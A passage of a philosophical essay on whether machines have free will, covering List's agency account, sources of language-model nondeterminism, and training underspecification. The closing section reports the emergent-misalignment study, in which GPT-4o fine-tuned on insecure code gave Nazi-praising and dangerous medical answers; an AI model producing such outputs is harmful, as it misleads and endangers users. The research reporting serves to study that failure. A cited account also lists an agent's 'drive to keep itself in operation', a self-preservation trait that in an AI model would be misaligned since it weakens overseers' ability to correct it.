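List replies first that scientists take the properties in their best theories to be real, at every level, unless something more basic rules them out. If the best theories of human behaviour describe people as having options, we should believe they do. Second, he says the critic has only repeated an assumption List made from the start, that the system is deterministic in its details. Openness at the coarse level means that the coarse state doesn't determine what comes next, and that remains true. Finally, there may be no most basic level. List and the mathematician Marcus Pivato showed that an endless series of levels, alternately deterministic and non-deterministic, is at least coherent.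 In such a world, nobody could say which description was the real one.

The last reply is of little use for computers. Whatever physicists discover about fundamental physics, a computer has a level at which engineers can save its complete state, run it again and get the same result. The second reply is better. Someone watching the doubling map has missed nothing about the digits so far, and studying them more closely would not reveal the next one. This person lacks a different kind of fact, and the dispute is about whether such facts matter when we ask what an agent could have done.

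List's reason for leaving them out comes from how people use the word "can". The linguist Angelika Kratzer argued that "can" always means "can, in view of something". I can get from London to Paris by plane, train or overnight bus in view of the transport available, but perhaps only by bus in view of my bank balance. Kratzer describes a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise, and a professor who calls the question senseless because, given the whole situation, the murderer obviously could not. The professor has misunderstood the judge, who was asking what was possible given certain aspects of the situation. List thinks the relevant aspects are the murderer's capacities as an agent.

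List's argument is convincing about what judges mean, but it does not refute the consequence argument, which concerns the details that List leaves out. Someone who accepts the consequence argument can agree with everything List says about levels and still insist that details the murderer had no say in settled which option he would take. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, goes further and argues that List's own assumptions commit him to the opposite conclusion, using a simple probabilistic model to connect physical determinism with the impossibility of doing otherwise at the level of the agent.

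List accepts that people would not have free will in his sense if psychologists found that a person's psychological state allowed only one action. He thinks this is unlikely, since genes, upbringing and social background have only ever explained part of the differences in what people do. Machines are more likely to lack free will in this sense, because a programmer can easily write a program whose goals and information always lead to one action.

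### Options and chance

The doubling map also shows that openness is not enough for choice. If we pick the starting number at random, its digits behave exactly like tosses of a fair coin, and nobody would say that the map chooses them.

List agrees, and distinguishes systems that are non-deterministic because chance decides what they do from agents, which are non-deterministic because they have options. A person with options may still be very likely to take a particular one. List dislikes alcoholic drinks, so his friends can predict that he will order something else in a restaurant, but he still has a choice.

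Predictability does not determine whether an agent has options. Hadley, in *A deterministic model of the free will phenomenon*, imagines an unpredictable agent that has none, a fairground figure that pours a cup of tea whenever someone inserts a coin and then either drinks it or doesn't. Hidden wheels control whether it drinks. Ten wheels with ten settings each would give the mechanism ten billion internal states, and an observer who could not see them could hardly predict the figure's behaviour.

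List still has to answer the luck objection, because on his account an agent's whole psychological state can be consistent with both A and B. He says three things can all be true when the agent does A: the agent endorses A and chooses it for that reason, B was also possible, and the intention to do A made the difference. When Martin Luther refused to take back his criticism of the Catholic Church, he reportedly said he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have taken it back, but only by betraying his values.

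Luther's endorsement and intention explain why his refusal was no accident, and compatibilists can accept both without adding that he could have done otherwise. If Luther would have refused in every similar situation in which he had the same intention, the option of not refusing contributes very little. List needs that option to call the refusal a choice, but it does not help to explain why the refusal was Luther's own.

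### Is a chess program free?

A chess program considers the legal moves, scores them and plays the best one. This looks like having options, evaluating them and choosing one, so List seems committed to calling the program free.

List would attribute free will to a system only if treating it as an agent were clearly better than describing it without goals or choices. He thinks chess programs and thermostats do not meet this condition. We can describe a chess program as a rule that leads from each position on the board to exactly one next position, and this seems to explain its play equally well. List would judge an AI system differently if it were so complex that explaining it without goals became practically impossible.

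However, nobody could write out the rule for a strong chess program position by position. The short way to state it is that the program plays the move with the highest score. List concedes in a footnote that if we need the scores to state the rule, we may not have got rid of the choice.

His 2011 paper suggests a better reason. Given the position and the scores, the program can make only one move, so it is deterministic even when we describe it as an agent. But this reason is flawed, because it would rule out free will in a far more capable machine that always took its best option, yet not in a chess program that picked at random between equally good moves.

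The two versions of List's paper on AI also differ on how much better the explanation in terms of agency has to be. In the draft, List (2024), it had to be indispensable, whereas the later version requires only "good explanatory reasons". On either standard, a new explanation could overturn the verdict on an unchanged machine, as with the Lovelace Test. List can reply that only the evidence would have changed, since he doesn't define agency by how we explain it. He would then have to say more about what distinguishes agents from other systems, apart from our explanations.

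### "I can, but I won't"

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that a car has no free will, a chess program has "a minimal kind" because it considers alternatives, and a human being has a lot (McCarthy, 2000). He wanted to build more free will into robots because a useful robot has to reason about what it could do.

McCarthy defined "can" for machines that are completely deterministic. In one example, several boxes send one another numbers according to fixed rules. One box keeps a running total, which starts at 0 and never goes down. A second box's rule makes it send a 2 at the first step, so the total jumps from 0 to 2 and will never be 1. To find out what the second box can do, he cuts the wire that leaves it and asks what would happen if someone fed other signals into the wire by hand. A signal of 1 would have made the total 1, so the second box can make the total 1,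 although it won't. A third box, which also sends numbers to the total, cannot make it 1, because the 2 arrives whatever the third box sends.

What a person can do depends on where we cut. If we cut between the person's muscles and joints, the person counts as able to jump over a building, because some sequence of movements would do it. If we cut where nerve signals reach the muscles, the person can no longer do that but can ride a unicycle, even without having learned. If we cut further in, where decisions begin, the person cannot dial the President's private number without knowing it. McCarthy thought each of these meanings of "can" is useful and that we should not look for a single best one.

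List's complaint about obsession applies here too. If we cut the wire outside the obsession, we count the obsessed person as able to stop. McCarthy could cut further in, but he noticed that repeated cuts might leave people able to do only what they actually do.

He also pointed out that East Germany denied its citizens choices, though it did not deny them the kind of freedom that some people hope to find in quantum mechanics. A person can therefore lose freedom without any change in physics, but the example does not show that choices are all that free will requires.

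### Language models as agents

List sets out conditions for free will in machines but does not claim that any current system meets them. The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela claims that some do. In a 2025 study, he examined two agents built on large language models and concluded that they had goals, made genuine choices and controlled their actions, according to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*. He calls this "functional free will". According to ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, he asks whether an observer has to assume that something makes free choices in order to understand its behaviour.

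List broadly agrees with Martela's approach but rejects the label "functional free will". Martela contrasts it with "physical" free will, and List worries that readers will take the functional kind to be inferior. In his view there is only one kind, and it belongs to agents, so he would not say that a laptop acquires free will when somebody installs the right program. Any free will would belong to the whole system that makes choices, just as it belongs to a person rather than to their brain.

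Many of these systems act only when someone prompts them, which is one of Nyholm's reasons for treating machines as junior partners of the people who direct them. List compares such a system to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He adds that a drone that guarded a coastline for months and responded to threats nobody had specified would be acting on its own initiative. This may satisfy List's three conditions, but it doesn't address Nyholm's point that somebody else decided the coastline needed guarding.

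### Free will without consciousness

List holds that free will neither requires consciousness nor guarantees it. A conscious being has experiences from its own point of view, whereas an outside observer can in principle check his three conditions for free will, which are goals, options and control. A hypothetical "philosophical zombie", which behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, could meet all three. A being that had experiences but never chose anything would be conscious but not free. List accepts that in nature free will and consciousness usually go together, and that some philosophers think nothing can have beliefs or goals without being conscious. He prefers a definition of free will that leaves that question open.

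List also separates free will from moral responsibility. Free will, in his sense, helps explain behaviour, while responsibility concerns what we may demand of an agent. Chimpanzees probably have goals, options and control, but we do not hold them morally responsible, because they largely lack the ability to think in moral terms. So a machine could meet his conditions for free will and still not be open to blame.

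*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology, objects that his conditions describe only functional autonomy, which is operational autonomy plus the ability to choose and adapt. The critics argue that only agents that can revise their ultimate goals in light of their values can have free will. They think this requires consciousness and emotions such as guilt and pride. They also cite experiments in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious.

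Those experiments are evidence about the ordinary idea of free will, and List has to take them seriously because he claims to capture common sense. They cannot show what a robot needs in order to choose. The critics also accuse him of treating higher-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal role, but he argues the opposite. Their better objection is the practical one that a company that can call its product free may find it easier to say that the system, not the company, made the decision. List separates free will from responsibility, so the company's excuse does not follow from his view, but people will see this only if they remember that he uses "free will" in this limited sense.

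### Believing oneself free

Perhaps a deterministic machine could not be free but could believe that it is. The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum (2022) define free will as the ability to violate physics, so by their definition nobody has it. But they think that a deterministic being in a deterministic world could "rightly and firmly" believe in its own free will. They base this on a design they call the Conscious Turing Machine, and add that any animal or machine with a brain of this design can exercise free will in the modest sense of choosing between options.

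McCarthy's robots suggest how a belief of this kind could be reasonable. Until a program that decides by reasoning has worked out what it will do, it has to treat every action it could produce as a possibility. Hadley offers another explanation, in which a deterministic agent values its independence and sets itself challenges to prove it is independent. By meeting them, the agent builds up a record of having been able to do otherwise.

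List doesn't want to reduce options to beliefs about options. He points out that economists distinguish the options people have from the ones they notice. A shopper who overlooks a cheaper brand on the bottom shelf could still have bought it. The example shows that people can have options without thinking about them, but not that the shopper could have bought the cheaper brand with every detail of the situation unchanged, which libertarians will say was their question.

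### Dropping the word, or grading the thing

If free will causes so much trouble, perhaps people who discuss machines should avoid it. Tollon, who objects to both senses of "autonomy", would rather discuss machines without the word, partly because people who use it are tempted to infer responsibility directly from autonomy. Tollon mentions less loaded ideas of autonomy, such as acting according to one's aims or acting without coercion or manipulation, but leaves others to develop one.

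These substitutes lead back to the old dispute over whether a machine's aims are its own. Courtenage argued that a machine's design is a kind of manipulation, so even "acting without manipulation" raises that question.

A paper from November 2026 tries to answer that question by degrees. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, holds that a digital agent needs five things:

- a drive to keep itself in operation;
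- the ability to start actions by itself;
- beliefs, intentions and a character that persist over time;
- the ability to recognise a good reason to act differently, and to act on it in at least some situations;
- a "personality frame", by which she means a stable core of preferences and higher-order goals.

Agency comes in degrees on this account, and she places current language models somewhere in the middle. They can reason about what to do, but most publicly available models act only on request. A system with all five features would meet what she calls the Natural Free Agency Condition.

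Sekatskaya requires memory and a lasting character, which List's conditions do not mention, but her requirement for alternatives is weaker than his. She holds that an agent could have done otherwise if, with the same stable character, it would have chosen differently in different circumstances. A deterministic machine can easily meet this condition.

She adds that a free agent's character must develop from within. She regards overwriting a system's values against its will as manipulation that undermines its freedom. This makes sense for a system that already has a character, but it is less clear how it applies to the training that gave the system its character, because before training there were no values to overwrite.

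## Why the same prompt can get different answers

How much we can learn about a machine's freedom from its varying answers depends partly on why they vary. When the weights and the prompt stay the same, a deployed language model's answers vary for two main reasons. Engineers deliberately add a random draw, and unintended rounding errors can change an answer even when the software always picks the most probable option.

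### The deliberate draw

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a simplified example in which an AI agent, a language model that can also take actions, handles a refund request. The model assigns a probability of 63.7% to "look up the order", 20.2% to "escalate the case", 14.2% to "ask for clarification" and 1.9% to "deny the request". Laid end to end, these probabilities cover the range from 0 to 1, and a pseudo-random number in that range determines the action. If the number is 0.50, the agent looks up the order; if it is 0.70, the agent escalates the case; and if it is 0.99, the agent denies the request.

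In ordinary conversation, the draw usually makes less difference. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026) asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each, at temperature 1, and also tried rephrased versions. The wording of the answers varied, but their average similarity of meaning was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1, though completely unrelated texts would score about 0.5. The method also compares numerical summaries of whole answers, so a single changed word that reversed the advice might not show up in the score.

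Fixing the seed should make the draw repeatable. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, a paper from November 2026, reports a small test of this at temperature 1. On a server the researchers controlled, all 34 repeated calls gave identical results. When they sent repeated requests with the same seed to a model hosted by another company, none of the four pairs of answers matched. The service may have ignored the seed. But a seed fixes only the draw, and the probabilities can also change slightly from one run to the next.

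### Why the order of addition matters

Computers round because they store most numbers with a limited number of significant digits. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company published in September 2025, gives an extreme example:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

In the first calculation, the computer adds 0.1 to an enormous number and doesn't have enough digits to record the change, so the 0.1 is lost. In the second, the enormous numbers cancel before the computer adds 0.1, so the answer is 0.1. Exact arithmetic would give 0.1 both times.

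A language model computes the score of each possible next token by adding up many numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and one token's score is the sum of 10.0 and seven copies of 0.04. If a single processor core adds them one at a time, it gets 10.04 at every step and rounds it back to 10.0, so the final score is 10.0. If two cores take four numbers each, the first core still gets 10.0, but the second gets 0.16, and the total of 10.16 rounds to 10.2. Another token with a score of 10.1 would rank above this one only in the first case.

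### Other people's requests

A server usually processes requests from many users together, in batches, to keep all of its cores busy. With a large batch, each core can do whole sums by itself, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores, as in the two-core example. The batch size depends on how many people are using the service, so the same prompt can get slightly different scores at quiet and busy times.

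Many engineers used to attribute the variation to the graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most language models. They thought that a GPU's cores finish in an unpredictable order and that the computer adds up their results in the order they arrive. Willison (2025), a software developer, wrote that he had believed this too.

Thinking Machines Lab showed that parallel hardware alone does not explain the different answers. Its example program multiplies the same two large tables of numbers on a GPU a thousand times and gets exactly the same result each time. Some GPU programs let the order in which numbers arrive affect their sum, but the ones that language models normally use to produce answers do not. The company says servers with other kinds of chips have the same problem with batches.

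Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, checked this by running each text twice alone before running it in a batch. The two solo runs always gave the same most probable token. Batches of 16, 32 and 64 produced exactly the same pattern of changes, which suggests that the software added the numbers in the same way for all three sizes. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty therefore attribute the changes to "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than to random noise.

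### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

Thinking Machines Lab gave the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large model from the Chinese company Alibaba, 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, through Feynman's date of birth, May 11, 1918. At the 103rd token, where his birthplace began, 992 answers continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are correct, since Queens is part of New York City, but later tokens in the two groups followed slightly different texts. The 992 answers must also have split later, because no complete answer appeared more than 78 times.

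The company then replaced the parts of the software that added numbers differently for different batch sizes. With the "batch-invariant" replacements, all 1,000 answers were identical. The repair slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with a first version of the repair and 42 seconds with an improved version.

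Rounding rarely changes any particular token. In Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty's test of a small model, using batches of 32 changed the most probable token in 62 of 32,640 next-token predictions, or 0.19%. But an answer contains many tokens. If each one had an independent 0.19% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change would be 17% in an answer of 100 tokens and 85% in an answer of 1,000.

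### Where a rounding error can change a word

All 62 changes happened where the two best scores were less than 0.05 apart, although only 4.3% of the decisions were that close.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) looked at token probabilities instead of the text. They tested four models on four kinds of GPU, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei. They put each test question in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16 with other questions and ran each set-up 50 times. A token's probability varied most from run to run when it was between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when it was close to 0 or 1. The pattern was much the same for every model and GPU.

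The scores varied by similar amounts everywhere, but softmax, the formula that turns scores into probabilities, produces larger changes in probability when the scores are close. If two tokens have equal scores, each has a probability of 50%, and raising one score by 0.1 raises its probability to 52.5%. If one token is ahead by 5, its probability is 99.33%, and the same increase raises it only to 99.39%.

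The two studies disagree about the effect of batch size. Fu and colleagues found that the variation grew with larger batches, while Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that its typical size changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64. This may be because the second study measured something different, the gap between the two best scores.

Rounding errors can also change the answer when the software samples. In the refund example, "look up the order" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.637. If a different batch moved the upper limit to 0.635, a draw of 0.636 would make the agent escalate the case instead. The seed and the pseudo-random number would be the same both times, so fixing the seed does not guarantee the same answer.

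### How repeatable are commercial models?

*Same Prompt, Different Answer* (Rover, Siqueira and colleagues, 2026) reports 4,104 experiments on eight models at temperature 0 with fixed seeds. Models accessed through a company's online service reproduced their own output only 22.1% of the time, compared with 95.6% for models running locally. The answers usually meant the same thing, which makes the variation easy to miss.

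Some differences are more serious. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, asked models to judge whether medical device documents met particular requirements. One required a study of blood glucose meters to include at least two meters and at least ten measurements per meter at each glucose level. In five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times.

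Suzuki tested seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in October 2026, each through two services. Each of the 14 model-service combinations received 70 prompts, five times on each of two days. All 14 gave varying output, and in 12 of them the verdict changed for at least one prompt. GPT-6 Luna on Microsoft's Azure service had the worst single-day result, with the verdict changing for 18 of the 70 prompts.

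These figures do not show how much of the variation came from rounding. Suzuki asked for temperature 0, but eight of the combinations rejected the setting. Google's four accepted the setting but ignored it, according to Google's documentation. Ordinary sampling could therefore explain much of the variation, and Suzuki does not try to separate the causes.

The older Claude Haiku 4.5 did run at temperature 0. With the same model version and settings, its full output varied for 31 prompts through Anthropic's own service but for only 2 through Amazon's. This suggests that how a company runs a model can greatly affect how much its output varies.

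Suzuki also ran a more controlled test on a single server with Google's open-weight model Gemma 4 31B, which anyone can download and run. Eight programs sent requests at the same time, and the two conditions differed only in whether the software was batch-invariant. The output varied for 58 of the 70 prompts without batch invariance and for none with it, but the batch-invariant run took 18% longer. Suzuki's employer benefits from this result because it sells a document-checking system that uses the method, but Thinking Machines Lab's experiment gave a similar result.

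### Getting rid of the variation

Batch size is not the only thing that can change the order of the sums. A server may process a long prompt in pieces of different sizes, or reuse stored calculations from an earlier request that began in the same way. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's mode gave exactly the same scores in every comparison. With another, Gemma 3 4B, it did not match once in 90 comparisons when the prompt was in pieces of different sizes. (A mismatch means that some score differed, not necessarily that the text would have changed.)

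Qin and colleagues built their own program, also called Vosti, and used mathematical proof to check that neither its scheduling nor its arithmetic could make the scores depend on other requests. Its results matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, but it was slower than the other two programs in their ordinary modes.

More precise numbers also help. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found no changed tokens when their small model used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, though this required roughly twice the memory and computation. They also trained the model to put more distance between its two best options. The share of answers that changed when the model ran in a batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but the model became slightly less accurate.

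A deterministic system can still give different answers on different hardware. When Suzuki moved the document-checking system to another GPU model, 34 of its 776 verdicts changed. Eleven days later, a second machine with the same GPU model reproduced the new results exactly.

### Unspecified, but not the machine's own

The Feynman answers are non-deterministic from the user's side, and nobody chose to have "New York City" appear in eight of a thousand answers. In this respect, the variation is less specified than ordinary sampling, which engineers add on purpose.

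The variation in answers depends on how many other people are using the server, though nothing they write appears in the answer. As with a hidden seed, there is a cause that the user cannot see. It would therefore be odd to treat the variation as a sign of independence, and it is not an example of the open future that libertarians about free will believe in, where more than one outcome is possible given the same past.

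Briegel and Müller think chance can help make an action the agent's own if it operates while the agent is going through its memories. Rounding differences do occur at the right stage, while the model is computing its answer. But server traffic triggers them, and they do not come from anything the model has learned, so they are more like a cosmic ray that might strike a robot's memory than like the robot's own recall.

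The case is more interesting for List, who describes an agent's options in terms of its beliefs, goals and surroundings. If we describe the Feynman runs only by the weights and the prompt, both "Queens" and "New York City" were possible answers, but only one was possible with the batch-invariant software. An engineer would then seem to have removed one of the model's options by changing the order in which a computer adds numbers.

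List could reply that weights and prompts still describe the model in too much detail. Many different prompts could give a model the same beliefs and goals, and some of those prompts might lead it to write "New York City" even on a repeatable server. I think this reply works, but it also means that making a model repeatable does not remove its options in List's sense, and that we don't need variation between runs to show that it has options.

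### Is variability part of thinking?

Thinking Machines Lab treats the variation as a fault to fix, but Joshi and colleagues call variability "the heart of artificial cognition". They think that demanding one fixed answer for each prompt hides a model's uncertainty, its alternative ways of reasoning and its rare failures.

In one of their tests, 17 models did four standard language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then reworded the questions without changing the correct answers and measured how much of its accuracy each model kept. They compared a single answer at temperature 0 with a majority vote among ten sampled answers. Depending on the task, Claude kept between 85% and 91% of its accuracy with the vote and between 79% and 82% with the single answer.

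This comparison gives one method ten attempts and the other only one. The majority vote also removes variation by reducing ten differing answers to one. The test is therefore good evidence for consulting a model several times, but not that unpredictable answers are valuable in themselves.

The usefulness of deliberate sampling is not a reason to keep rounding differences. Joshi and colleagues distinguish the two and accept that exact repeatability is useful for finding faults. Qin and colleagues define a deterministic system as one that gives the same output when the prompt and the starting state of the sampler are the same. By that definition, a deterministic system could still sample ten different answers from ten seeds, take a vote, and repeat the whole procedure exactly the next day.

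An AI agent's actions can vary more without its answers becoming more accurate. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents answered 20 questions five times each. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average number of different action sequences from 1.0 to 2.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and from 1.0 to 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy stayed at 75% for Gemini and 85% for Claude.

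Joshi and colleagues have a stronger case about safety testing. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous answer to some prompt. A test at temperature 0 might never reveal it, but if the company samples in normal use and a million people send that prompt, about 10,000 will get the dangerous answer. Testers should therefore sample such a system's answers many times.

Even so, the model computes the probabilities that sampling reveals whether or not anyone samples from them. Rounding differences incidentally reveal near-ties, because they change a word only where two options are almost equal. Fu and colleagues suggest that the probabilities from a single run could be used to estimate how sensitive an answer is to rounding. The 80 answers about Feynman are evidence that the model had several near-ties, which an engineer could have found in its scores from a single run.

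## Whether anyone specified what training produces

Training produced the near-ties in the model's probabilities behind the Feynman answers. Johnson holds that a machine only ever learns as it was programmed to learn. If so, perhaps the people who wrote the training procedure also specified those probabilities. How plausible this is depends on how far the procedure determines its results.

### When learning leads to random choices

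Learning often leads to a policy with no randomness. Researchers usually describe a learner's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The learner looks for the policy with the highest total reward, where each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by $\gamma$, a number below 1.

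If there are finitely many states and actions, and the learner can always see which state it is in, at least one of the best policies is deterministic. In each state, some action has the highest expected long-run reward, and taking a worse one some of the time can only lower the average. If two actions tie, choosing between them at random is just as good as always taking the same one.

The guarantee fails when the learner can't tell some states apart. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, prove this with a two-state example. Their example is like a robot moving between two rooms that look identical to it. In the first room, the left door leads to the second room and earns a point, while the right door is locked and trying it loses a point. In the second room, the right door leads back and earns a point,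 and the left door is locked.

A robot with no memory has only two deterministic policies, always left and always right. If it always goes left, it gets through at most once and then pushes at a locked door for ever. If it tosses a coin each time, it breaks even on average. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the totals are:

| Robot | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Always tries the same door | −8 at best |
| Picks a door at random, half and half | 0 on average |
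| Remembers its last choice and alternates | 8 at worst |
| Can tell the rooms apart | 10 |

The coin flip helps this robot because it makes up for something the robot cannot see, but memory or better eyesight would help more. Williams and Singh later tested a way for such agents to learn their action probabilities in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*.

Language models acquire probabilities for a different reason. In the first and longest stage of training, a model predicts the next token of existing text, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a phrase continues with one word 70% of the time and another 30%. A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 has an average penalty of 0.76. The average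 penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Engineers wrote the penalty, but the 70% came from the habits of many writers, who did not intend to set a model's probabilities.

### A game with an answer of 40%

Randomness can also be the best policy because an opponent is watching. In the following game, Row and Column each show heads or tails at the same time. The table gives Row's winnings, which Column pays.

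| | Column shows heads | Column shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row shows heads** | 2 | −1 |
| **Row shows tails** | −1 | 1 |

If Row shows heads with probability $p$, Row wins on average

$$2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1$$

when Column shows heads, and

$$-p + (1-p) = 1 - 2p$$

when Column shows tails. The two are equal at $p = 0.4$, where Row wins 0.2 a round whatever Column does. Any other value of $p$ gives Column an opening. If Row shows heads half the time, for instance, Column can always show tails, and Row only breaks even. The same calculation gives 40% heads for Column. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

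A program can learn to play heads 40% of the time even though no programmer specified that figure. Suppose two programs play each other repeatedly. Before each round, each program works out whether heads or tails would have earned it more against all of its opponent's moves so far, then plays that side, or heads if there is a tie. Row plays heads in 30% of the first 10 rounds, 55% of the first 20, 36% of the first 100 and 42% of the first 1,000. The mathematician Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player games of this kind the shares always approach an equilibrium.

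Neither program makes a random choice, so the 40% is only a long-run frequency. An opponent who knew the method could predict every move and win. To prevent this, a program has to choose at random, using the 40% as a probability.

Poker programs did this on a much larger scale. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta published Cepheus, which had learned a two-player form of Texas hold'em by playing against itself for more than two months on thousands of processor cores. Because a player who never bluffs is easy to read, Cepheus bluffs with certain hands at rates it learned. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at a six-player form of the game, regularly making a kind of opening bet that experts had considered a mistake.

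### Is an implied number a specified number?

The 40% figure follows from the payoffs and the aim of playing safely as strictly as the hundredth Bernoulli number follows from the rules of arithmetic. A defender of Johnson could say that the machine only learned what the rules already implied, so whoever wrote the rules specified the result.

But as Turing pointed out, people can write rules without knowing what follows from them. The rules can even produce the opposite of what people want. Suppose a designer wants more heads and raises Row's prize for matching heads from 2 to 3. The two averages become $4p - 1$ and $1 - 2p$, which are equal when $p$ is one third. Row now shows heads less often than before, because Column has become warier of showing heads. The designer wanted the opposite result, despite having written everything that determines it.

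An implied result is therefore specified only in the sense that someone wrote the procedure that implies it. Even so, the designer could have calculated it in advance, and anyone who did the calculation would have got the same answer, because the game has one equilibrium. Most training procedures have no such single answer, since many different sets of weights do almost equally well at the task.

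### The same code and data, but a different model

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new examples like those used in training, much as the equation $x + y = 10$ has many solutions. These models can still behave differently on other examples.

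Training software uses random numbers, for instance to set the starting weights and to shuffle the examples, so training has a seed separate from the one for sampling answers. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only this seed. On ordinary test photographs, the average accuracy was 75.9%, with a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, it was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Any two of the classifiers typically disagreed on 16% of the ordinary photographs, even though their scores were almost identical.

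D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from failures that come from the training data. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Any model trained on those photographs would probably do the same, even though nobody intended it, because the ink did predict cancer in them. The training data for the 50 image classifiers, however, did not determine how they would behave on pixelated photographs, so their behaviour depended on the seed.

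Six years later, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, found the same pattern in a model that transcribes speech. They trained the model further on 460 hours of clear recordings, six times from the same starting weights. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new clear recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection of recordings from many volunteers. The version that did best on the clear recordings did worst on Common Voice.

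The seed also affected some speakers more than others. In a third collection, error rates were highest for Black speakers, and the six versions' error rates for them differed by 4.68 points. Most of the variation probably came from the order of the training examples, but Ginjala and colleagues did not control the order of the arithmetic, so rounding may also have contributed.

The six seeds were 1234, 2222, 3333, 5678, 1111 and 4444. A person typed these numbers, and once the seed, code, data and rounding were fixed, training could produce only one model. But determining a result does not seem to be enough to specify it. Otherwise, whoever typed "1234" would have specified an error rate for every group of speakers, which is hard to believe because that person could not have known what difference the number would make and would have accepted 1235 just as readily.

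These experiments also weaken Johnson's explanation of learning. All six speech models learned as they were programmed to learn, so the programming cannot explain why one misheard certain speakers more than another did. If she answers that the designers took a risk by leaving this difference to a random seed, she concedes that they did not decide it.

The seed's influence varies. When Ginjala and colleagues used 960 hours of more varied speech, its effect on most fairness measures shrank but did not disappear. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Most runs developed very similarly, with a few outliers. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared such models' next-token probabilities. Models with different seeds first became more alike,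 then diverged sharply. The larger ones slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. Agreement came sooner and more reliably for common words than for rare ones. If this continues at larger sizes, the seed will have little effect on how a big model continues an ordinary sentence and more on what it does in unusual situations.

### Training on insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a result they had not been looking for. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot model, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

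The researchers then asked the model about other things, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or how to make money quickly. Some answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice, although the 6,000 examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

The size of the effect depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original study found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers picked afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions they chose in advance, the rate was 6%. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and the eight questions, 7.5% of the answers were misaligned. The gap between this model and a control was widest when a user offered to grant the model a wish, and almost vanished when a user complained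 about a husband.

Betley and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they trained the model on secure code for the same requests, to see whether any training on code would have this effect. In Schreiber and Goldstein's version of this control, the model gave misaligned answers only 0.2% of the time. In the second, the insecure code was the same, but the users gave a legitimate reason for requesting it, such as teaching a security class. The original study found no broad misalignment after this training either. Betley and colleagues suggested that training on insecure code causes broad misalignment when the code implies bad intentions, and that a legitimate reason removes that implication.

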